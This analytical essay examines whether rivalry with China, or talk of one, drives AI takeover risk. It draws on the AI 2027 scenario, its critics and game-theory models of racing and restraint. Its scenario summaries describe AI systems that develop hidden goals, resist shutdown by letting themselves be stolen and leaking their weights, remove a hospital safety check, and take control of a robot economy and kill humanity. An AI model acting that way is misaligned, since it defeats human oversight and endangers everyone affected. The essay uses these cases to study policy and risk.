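| Chinese spies steal Agent-2 | DeepCent's weaker models | Both |
| Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team | The theft | State direction |
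| Agent-4 develops goals of its own | Training that rewards results more reliably than honesty | Neither |
| Officials join the Oversight Committee | Fear of misalignment, company power and job losses | State direction |
| The committee keeps Agent-4 running | DeepCent's position two months behind | Neither |
| Politicians come to rely on Agent-5 | The quality of its advice | Neither |
| The armed forces take humans out of the loop | Reports of new Chinese weapons | Both |
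| Factories make robots by the million | The arms build-up and private investment | Neither |
| Both countries adopt Consensus-1 | Fear of each other's arsenals | Both |
| Consensus-1 kills humanity | Its control of a robot economy | Neither |
| Slowdown ending: OpenBrain acquires its rivals' computing power | The need to protect its lead over China | State direction |

Six of the twelve steps to the race ending need neither a state nor a foreign rival, and they include the two that the rest depend on. Agent-4 becomes misaligned because of how OpenBrain trains it, and it stays in use because the people in charge are afraid to stop. In the story, they are afraid because of China, but an American company two months behind could frighten a board of directors just as much. The table doesn't show how much more likely or how much faster China and the Pentagon make each step. For example, investors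 might pay for robot factories in peacetime, but governments would have less reason to waive the rules for them without an arms race.

### The plot without China or the Pentagon

If China had no serious AI programme, the plot would lose the theft, the cyberattacks and the treaty, along with the best argument for leaving Agent-4 running. The American competitors are further behind than DeepCent. In July 2027 they release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain needs roughly three months, from October to January, to replace Agent-4 with an aligned model of similar ability. A company with a six-month lead could do that and still be ahead. China therefore makes a large difference in the original plot, because with DeepCent so close behind, the same pause would lose OpenBrain the lead.

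This estimate depends on how hard AI 2027 assumes the repair would be, and AI 2027 acknowledges that its slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. OpenBrain's managers might also refuse to pause even with a comfortable lead, because the evidence was ambiguous and stopping would be expensive.

If the American labs are closer together, commercial rivalry alone can be enough to make a company use a model that might be misaligned. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant written in a research training programme with the team's help, gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind at the start of 2027. It assumes that several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026 and probably still would be in 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind, but the American companies rush anyway, because whichever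 slows down will lose to the others. One of them, NeuroMorph, finds that its model knowingly removed a safety check from hospital software, which killed four patients. The company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 percent. But because OpenBrain is pulling ahead, it then starts using a new model internally although it cannot rule out hidden misalignment.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the AI Futures Project's variant of AI 2027, the domestic race produces the dangerous model, and international rivalry lets it seek refuge and allies abroad when its makers turn against it. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and allies itself with DeepCent's AI. The American government orders tests in which a competitor's model examines Agent-4, and the president has OpenBrain switch it off. Agent-4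 then publishes its own weights and offers its help to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. A LessWrong reader discussing the scenario describes an outcome in which another Consensus-1 enforces a treaty and limits Agent-4 to a quarter of the resources in space.

If the race with China continued but the Pentagon kept AI out of its weapons and command systems, OpenBrain would still automate its research, and the race would still discourage a pause. Agent-5 would still advise politicians, and AI 2027 says that people have probably lost control by the end of 2027, before the large military deployments of 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-5 avoids an open coup at that stage because humans still have nuclear weapons and greater physical strength and might stop it permanently. An army that did not depend on AI would keep the ability to bomb a data centre for much longer.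 That would help only if someone gave the order, and by then the people who could give it would be taking Agent-5's advice.

Much of the path to takeover would remain if there were only commercial rivalry, without China or the Pentagon. Companies would still automate AI research, training would still produce a misaligned model, and a close competitor would still give managers a reason to ignore ambiguous warnings. Businesses and politicians would adopt the model's successor because it is useful, and investors would pay for robots because they are profitable. The model could also obtain a weapon without access to a military. In July 2027 of the scenario, outside testers find that the much weaker Agent-3-mini can, after some retraining, guide amateurs in designing a biological weapon.

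Without a race with China or military use, the path to takeover would be slower and easier to interrupt. Officials could halt a suspicious model without giving China the lead, and the military would have no reason to give it weapons. Companies would also have no arms treaty under which to replace their models with a single successor, so the AI would need another way to deal with its rivals. Commercial rivalry could plausibly give a misaligned AI great influence over the economy and politics, but it is a weaker explanation of how that AI would gain control of enough force to make its power permanent.

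### Whose side the plot takes

The blogger SE Gyges reads *AI 2027* as a variation on an OpenAI business plan. OpenBrain resembles OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work, and in the slowdown ending the government closes OpenBrain's competitors and lets it absorb their staff and hardware. Gyges also objects that Chinese AI in the story is always misaligned while American AI might be aligned, which makes AI safety and an American victory the same goal. A company in the story comes close to ruling the world, and Gyges thinks this should have been the headline instead of one danger among several.

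A defender replied on LessWrong that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns, and that the plot would work with any other company in the lead. Gyges was not persuaded by the second point, arguing that Google, for example, would be more likely to use a much better model internally than to sell it. The defender also said that the scenario includes two long passages on how company leaders or officials might seize power, and that DeepCent would probably also build a misaligned AI if it won.

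The charge of favouring one company fits poorly with the race ending, in which OpenBrain ignores its own safety team and its AI exterminates humanity. In the 2026 variant, the president even takes most of OpenBrain's computing power and sells it to a competitor with a more trustworthy model. The complaint about China is stronger. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute DeepCent's failure to its lack of alignment expertise and its reliance on a quick fix, which is plausible for a lab that is behind. But China's AI is misaligned in both endings and in the variant, and the hopeful ending is the one in which America wins. There is no version in which a Chinese lab catches the problem first or Washington accepts the pause that Beijing offers.

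Gyges and the scenario's defenders also disagree about its effect on policymakers who read it. When Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Gyges takes this as proof that the scenario succeeds as a warning about China but not about AI. Another LessWrong commenter found it encouraging that Vance did not dismiss a pause, and pointed out that the US government had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade before the scenario appeared. Vance's answer fits both readings, since he accepted that AI might escape control but still worried first about what China would do.

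## The argument that race talk creates the race

Gyges complained that *AI 2027* had left the vice president more worried about China than about AI. Other critics make a similar complaint about companies, politicians and Aschenbrenner. They usually make three claims without distinguishing them: that the race is largely an exaggeration, that people who gain from it promote it, and that promoting it helps to bring it about. These claims need different evidence, because a company can have selfish reasons to warn of a rival that exists, and an imaginary race can become real if enough officials act on it.

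Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration. They also conceded that the rhetoric was partly a response to real competition. Research groups were vying for a small pool of talent, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

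### Whether there is a race to win

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a May 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. According to Transformer, the fiction is specifically a race towards decisive strategic advantage, and he considers it dangerous because it distorts reality and could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's main evidence is that Beijing's published plans focus on spreading AI through the economy. Its article is based on another paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with the article's author and others, so it does not independently confirm his view.

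The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a race needs a finish line. The race to the Moon had one, they argue, but countries keep accumulating military AI capabilities with no set end point. A country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival, whether by conquering it, destroying its AI research or credibly threatening to annihilate it. Arbel and Tokson think officials should say so if this is what they mean by winning. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, raises the same doubts about a finish line and a decisive winner.

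Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader who speeds up often makes its competitors faster too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek in China had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own systems on them. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

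Aschenbrenner could accept all of this, since he wants to lock down the labs because their knowledge leaks. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. The disagreement is over AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, agrees that there is no single threshold to cross, but argues that a small lead could widen quickly once one side automates AI research. A critic who rejects the race therefore has to reject the acceleration that both scenarios assume, as well as the idea of a single threshold.

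### Who promotes the race

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch, according to Transformer, which cites the *New Yorker*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, the chief executive of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

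Transformer also describes what companies and investors have used the argument to ask for:

| Who | Request | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | China is outspending the United States |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China could overtake America economically and militarily |
| Nvidia | Fewer controls on chip exports | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |
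| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests | The bill would let China take the lead |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | No patchwork of state AI laws | Slower innovation would let China surge ahead |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI |

Anthropic and Nvidia draw opposite conclusions about chips from the same rivalry with China. This fits a remark by Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. But the two companies could both be right that there is a competition, even though they disagree about how to compete.

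Abiri, who teaches law in China, studied companies' responses to the White House's request in early 2025 for advice on its AI Action Plan. He finds in them a belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI laws might undermine national security. By Transformer's count, its submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly.

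These documents are good evidence that companies invoke the race to get what they want. They are weaker evidence that companies invented it, because Trump had already ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and a firm that wanted something from that plan had an incentive to repeat the government's language.

Abiri finds that both parties at congressional hearings talk about beating China but disagree about what that means for regulation. Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz warn against European-style regulation, while Democrats argue that well-designed rules could help America lead. Appeals to the race do not always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI said the country would lose the race without it. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law.

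Some promoters also had little to gain financially. Transformer includes two research centres among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Both were funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that is also Transformer's main funder. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) finds a deep conviction in the early writings of Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI is a winner-take-all game. Even a plainly commercial motive is only a reason to check a claim about China against what China is doing.

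### Aschenbrenner's essay as an act

In a response to *Situational Awareness* in the summer of 2024, Oxford researcher Gideon Futerman accused Aschenbrenner of helping to create the danger he claimed to describe. Drawing on securitization theory, Futerman argues that presenting superintelligence as a matter of American survival encourages officials to accept emergency measures they would otherwise reject, including The Project.

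Part of his evidence is a word count. Aschenbrenner writes "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. He uses "existential" seven times, three times about an "existential race" with China and only once clearly about the danger that AI poses to humanity. His greatest fear is the theft of the key model weights by China or another adversary just before the intelligence explosion, not the explosion itself. The counts show the essay's emphasis but cannot show its effect on readers, and anyone predicting a government takeover would have to mention national security often.

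Futerman also relies on Nathan Sears's historical finding that governments have tended to neglect threats to all of humanity when they saw the same issue as a contest between nations. He argues that expert communities have repeatedly influenced which view prevailed, so he takes an insider's essay seriously even if few politicians have heard of its author.

Futerman's best argument is about Aschenbrenner's plan to use America's lead for safety. Officials will fund The Project only if they believe the nation's survival depends on winning, but once America is ahead, they must set that belief aside and slow down. Futerman doubts they could, because a security establishment can keep feeling that it is in a race even when it has no close competitor. The president in the race ending of *AI 2027* behaves this way.

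Futerman also thinks Aschenbrenner's argument against pausing is circular. Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words as clearly not the way, builds his case for a national effort on that basis, and then gives the national contest as a reason America cannot pause. Futerman adds that if AGI costs ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner expects, only a government that feared for its survival would pay for it. Without that fear, AGI would arrive later and a pause would sacrifice little. This point has held up less well, because American companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, as Transformer notes, without any Project to pay for them.

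Futerman does not show that officials accepted Aschenbrenner's claim about national survival, and he admits that it is unclear how seriously people outside AI safety circles take Aschenbrenner. He argues that the essay is either influential, and so dangerous, or irrelevant. But it could also persuade officials to do something useful, such as tightening security at the labs. Futerman agrees that better security would help but thinks ordinary politics could provide it. The essay also cannot have started the American effort to hold China back, since the chip controls of October 2022 came 20 months before it. If talk created the race, it came from many people over several years, and Aschenbrenner's essay came late.

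Futerman's later work relied less on the claim that race talk creates the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. It concludes that a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. This argument would hold even if the race were real and talk had played no part in creating it.

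### Support for safety rules and military standards

Race talk could also do harm at home by making people less willing to accept rules. The public seems to support rules to begin with. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents judged invented policies whose features varied at random so that researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Support for regulating AI was highest in Britain and the two supposed racers, China and the United States.

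Framing can change such opinions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. But that result doesn't show how much a frame about China would change opinions, and the seven-country experiment varied policy features, not how a rival was described. If voters do prefer safety, race talk may matter more through its effect on officials than through its effect on voters.

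In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that race talk has already affected how the military judges AI. They start from the risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Engineers set similar limits for single components. At the second-highest of four standard levels, a safety system may fail once in every 1,000 to 10,000 times it is needed.

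Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of this tradition without its numbers. A safety case used to be a structured argument that a particular system was safe enough for a particular use. In the labs' documents, it may support a claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without stating a probability or defining catastrophe. They argue that the supposed race with China is the excuse for this, because rapid adoption itself comes to count as proof of an American lead. Evaluators then test a model's general capabilities instead of measuring how often it fails at a given military task. Their example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to devise ways to evaluate such models. It tested general capabilities, and its work ended in a new unit for rapid experimentation.

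Starr worked out his thresholds during the nuclear arms race. That supports Khlaaf and Myers West's view that lower standards are a choice, but it also means that a race does not by itself produce them. Another plausible explanation for the missing numbers is that nobody knows how to calculate a failure rate for a model that people can use for almost anything, so Task Force Lima's methods might have been just as loose if China had no AI industry.

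More direct evidence comes from Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon. When he ordered the integration of AI into a variety of military systems, he said that military AI would be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson). He gave the race as his reason for accepting more risk. He may have wanted to move fast anyway, but he evidently thought this reason would be persuasive.

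Critics of race talk disagree about what should replace it. Futerman wants governments to see superintelligence as a threat to all of humanity. Khlaaf and Myers West regard warnings about existential risk as speculative, and blame the labs and the organizations that issue such warnings for displacing ordinary safety engineering.

### What Beijing responds to

Werner points out that American warnings about China also reach people in China. If Chinese leaders came to believe that whoever loses the race will be permanently subjugated, they would have reason to do whatever it takes to catch up, or to stop the country in the lead, perhaps by moving against Taiwan. Each side's efforts would then confirm the other's fears. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it.

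However, most of the Chinese actions that Werner describes were responses to American ones. After the United States restricted chip exports, China restricted its own exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. The fund was the third round of state investment in a decade, so the policy predates the export controls. Chinese leaders were also using competitive language before Aschenbrenner. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

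American capabilities might alarm Beijing even if nobody in Washington spoke of a race. IAPS argues that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and that the size of the gap is what matters. Chinese capabilities also influence how Americans talk about a race. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the model as proof that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

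The critics can still reply that race talk influences policy. Transformer reports that the belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate helped bring about the chip controls. If so, race talk affected China through those controls. This is more plausible than the idea that Chinese leaders react to essays, but race talk would be only one cause of the controls, since American officials also had ordinary military reasons to restrict advanced chips.

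Only one piece of testimony concerns the effect of words alone. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told one meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, and someone losing a policy argument at home may be glad to blame a foreign cause. Race talk has not ruled out diplomacy, though. Transformer also mentions a 2026 report that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI.

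### What would show that talk caused the race

To show causation, the critics need to compare what governments did with what they would have done if they had faced the same rival and had the same chips but heard less about a race. Chinese records would help most. The case would be strong if officials cited American speeches or plans in internal papers as the reason for new spending, and made the decision before any new export control or model release. It would be weak if spending rose and fell with access to chips, regardless of speeches.

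In the United States, a researcher could look for a safety rule that officials had drafted and were ready to adopt, then dropped after lobbying about China. The researcher would need notes from the meetings showing that the argument changed someone's mind, since an official who already disliked the rule might have used China as an excuse. The researcher could also compare rules that lobbyists opposed by citing China with similar rules that they opposed by citing only cost.

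An experiment could measure the effect on opinion more cleanly. Voters or congressional staff would read the same proposal for testing frontier models. A randomly chosen third would first read that China was close behind, another third that an uncontrolled AI would endanger both countries, and the rest nothing extra. Lower support in the first group would show that race framing weakens support for safety rules, at least for a while and among the people tested. This result would not show that Beijing would respond by racing, which depends on what each government expects to gain or lose when the other speeds up.

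## When belief in a race produces one

Talk of a race can create one only if a government that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when this condition holds.

### A game with two states

Two states each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back from building superintelligence or to race for it. A state's payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that state, is *a* if both hold back, *b* if it races alone, *c* if it holds back alone, and *d* if both race. We assume that *d* is greater than *c*, so a state does better by racing if its rival races.

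If b is greater than a, the state also does better by racing when its rival shows restraint, so racing is its best choice whatever it believes about the other side. If both states would still prefer joint restraint to a joint race, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds this structure in the familiar argument that if we don't build it, they will, and gives Aschenbrenner as an example. Talk of a race can't start one in such a game, because both states would race anyway.

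If a is greater than b, the best choice depends on expectations. Let p be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that its rival will restrain. On average restraint is then worth pa + (1 − p)c, and racing is worth pb + (1 − p)d. Restraint is at least as good when

p ≥ (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

Here a − b is what the state gains by matching a rival's restraint, and d − c is what it loses by restraining while the rival races. This is a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer joint restraint but each will race if it expects the other to.

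Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Each state gets 6 if both hold back. If AI stays under control, a state gets 10 for racing alone, 1 for holding back alone, and 3 if both race. But any race has a chance q of ending in loss of control, which leaves both states with nothing, so the last three payoffs are multiplied by (1 − q) in expectation.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Race alone (b) | Restrain alone (c) | Both race (d) | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
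|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | No level is enough |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/6 |

The game changes character at q = 0.4, where racing alone is worth 6, the same as joint restraint.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60 percent chance Beijing will hold back, and a year of speeches about the race lowers this to 40 percent. If q is 0.5, Washington switches from restraint to racing. Beijing notices, loses confidence in American restraint and races too, so the speeches have caused the race they described. If q is 0.2, Washington was already racing before the speeches. If q is 0.7, it continues to hold back, because 40 percent is still well above its threshold of one in six. Whether race talk is self-fulfilling therefore depends on how dangerous a government thinks AI is.

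The two governments may also disagree about q. If Washington puts it at 0.2 and Beijing at 0.7, Washington races. If Beijing knows Washington's estimate, it expects no restraint and races too, even though it thinks a race will probably end in disaster. One confident government is enough to start a race, so each side needs to know what the other believes about control as well as what it intends to do.

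*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind the case for racing. The last is that some other actor is racing or is likely to. This assumption makes no difference when q is 0.2 but is decisive when q is 0.5.

Race talk can also change the payoffs, which is how the securitization that Futerman criticizes would work in the game. If leaders come to think that losing to a rival is worth nothing, so that c is 0 instead of 0.5, the confidence they need at q = 0.5 rises from 50 to 60 percent. If they also think winning is worth 12 instead of 10, racing alone is worth as much as joint restraint. If they value winning any more than that, they will race whatever they expect the rival to do.

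### Which game the two countries are in

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma because the assumptions that make winning attractive also make racing dangerous. A decisive military advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. But a sudden jump also leaves little time to develop ways to control the AI. In the game, whatever raises b therefore tends to raise q too.

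They make a similar argument about war. A country could race without a serious risk of attack only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, could not see how close it was, or thought they might win themselves. If rivals did not understand, there would be no race to win. The project's data centres and energy use would make it hard to hide. Rivals who thought they could win would have to be so close behind that the leading country had no time for safety. Even a country that won and kept its AI under control would have given a few people the means to overthrow its government, which makes victory worth less to a democracy.

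Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the two countries would rather both hold back than race, provided the danger is "non-negligible". The main objection is that the danger would have to be greater than that. In the illustrative game, racing is still the better choice at a 30 percent chance of losing control, which is far from negligible.

Their two examples require very different levels of confidence that a rival will hold back. In one, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. They accept that a state concerned with its survival would build it. By the same reasoning, the United States would hold back only if it was at least 90 percent sure that China would too. The other example is a payoff table. As printed, it gives 2 to a country that cooperates alone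 and 0 to one that defects alone, which would make cooperation the best choice in every case and contradicts their text. With those two numbers swapped, the required confidence is (1 − 0) / ((10 − 2) + (1 − 0)), or one in nine. They say that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation", which is right if the threshold is near one in nine, but not if it is 90 percent.

Katzke and Futerman are more persuasive on whether inspectors could check for cheating. Arms control often fails because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance also reveals military secrets. They think a ban on superintelligence would largely avoid this problem, because the largest training runs are easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI and no economy would yet depend on them. They admit verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or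 needed much less computing power.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so restraint can only mean building it more safely, not banning it. It also assumes that both countries see the risks the same way, which excludes the case in which one confident government sets off a race.

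In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however bad the shared catastrophe would be. Something similar happens in the two-state game when a state is certain its rival will race. It compares 3(1 − q) for racing with 1(1 − q) for holding back, and the first is larger for every q below 1. The danger cancels out because it is the same whether one state races or both do. A warning about AI can therefore help keep two restrained states restrained, but it may have no effect on two that are already racing.

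The danger no longer cancels out if a second racer makes disaster more likely. Suppose that control is lost half the time when one state races and nine times in ten when both do. If the other state races, holding back is then worth 0.5 and joining is worth 0.3, so a state should hold back even if it knows the other will not.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build this possibility into a fuller model. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins while pausing has none. Pausing makes victory less likely but not impossible. In a winner-takes-all contest, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C, where C can be as large as one likes. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what building superintelligence would take, their formulas give two turning points:

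- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races, because this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent.

Doubling the technological uncertainty in the model lowers the two figures to about 0.8 and 2.2. States that doubt whether anyone can build superintelligence have less reason to race to develop it.

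The outcome also depends on how close the rivals are. A country well ahead may be willing to pause, but the one behind still sees a chance to overtake it, and the temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Stafford and colleagues, using an earlier model, also found closely matched competitors especially dangerous. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is only two months behind when the Oversight Committee votes.

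Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, so a moratorium may be closer to each state's self-interest than most people assume. As evidence they cite expert statements, opinion polls, an executive order by Biden and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But the polls are mostly American, and Trump has revoked the order. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The model also assigns both countries the same cost of losing control, C, although Washington and Beijing may see the danger quite differently.

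Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could make cooperation against proliferation possible.

### How much safety a racer gives up

A racing state or company can still decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this decision. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

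A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, which means that the greatest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions:

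| What the teams know | Two teams, full enmity (e = 1) | Two teams, half enmity (e = 0.5) | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity (e) makes the race safer, and in most cases so does having fewer teams. The effect of fewer teams supports Aschenbrenner's argument that merging the American labs would reduce the pressure on them to cut corners. The effect of enmity supports part of the critics' case, since language that makes a rival's victory sound like the end of everything raises e. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because teams gain less from skipping precautions when skill decides the winner.

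Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader needs to cut safety only enough to stay ahead of the second-place team. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (1) and a lead of 0.3, the winning AI has only a 30 percent chance of being safe. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it needs to take such a risk.

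This result depends on the strong simplification that every team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the others. Teams also cannot decline to build the AI or stop halfway. Abraham and colleagues add that the model leaves out the incentives behind the teams' decisions to invest. Because e cannot exceed 1, a disaster in the model is never worse than losing to an enemy, whereas the case for restraint between states relies on extinction being worse than defeat.

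Information may help competitors avoid a dangerous race when they can watch and respond to one another. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models of this in 2026, both about companies, though they suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. The first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can each stop for good. If a firm sees at once that its rival has stopped, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, the two may race until disaster is certain.

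Trust has a similar effect in that paper. Each firm suspects that its rival may be "crazy", meaning it will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium, or stable pattern of choices, ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. If it is weak, two rational firms almost never race forever. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for that news before stopping itself.

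*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the most capable AI is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. When the risk is low, racing is a stable outcome but lasting joint restraint is not. When the risk is high and each firm bases its speed on current conditions, the firms can settle on keeping pace with safety research, but not on racing regardless of it. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, much as in the two-state game.

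In one of their numerical examples, which falls in this middle range, a firm with a small lead could let its rival catch up. If the rival would then slow down too, the leader gains by waiting. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing at once, measured against its initial rate of profit. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race. The technology and the danger are the same in both cases, so the leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do.

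Two further results bear on proposals for a slowdown. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader will not wait for safety research to catch up, because the existing models remain dangerous throughout the pause and pausing would sacrifice too much growth. When firms use new models internally before releasing them, a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before its rival finds out, so in the middle range joint restraint survives only if the delay before release is short enough.

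These results conflict with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman less than they first seem to, because learning that a rival is just behind gives the leader a reason to take risks, while learning that the rival has stopped gives the leader a reason to stop too. An agreement would therefore benefit most from inspections that confirm a pause without revealing how far each side had got. Such inspections may not be possible, since an inspector who checks that a training run has ended will probably also learn how large it was.

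### Sabotage in place of trust

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states might restrain each other without trust. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, had placed the "AI War" advertisement two months earlier. The three argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival controls it, so states will disable a threatening project instead of waiting for it to succeed. The prospect of being disabled should deter anyone from starting such a project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

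In the two-state game, the threat of sabotage lowers b. When q = 0.2, racing alone is worth 8 and no amount of trust would produce restraint. If a sabotaged project is worth 3 to its owner and sabotage succeeds with probability m, the value of racing alone becomes 8 − 5m, which falls below 6 once m exceeds 40 percent. A state with little fear of losing control of its AI might then hold back because it fears sabotage.

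If this is right, the kind of national project that Aschenbrenner predicts and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission requested would be a target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that the "typical outcome of a Superintelligence Manhattan Project is extreme escalation".

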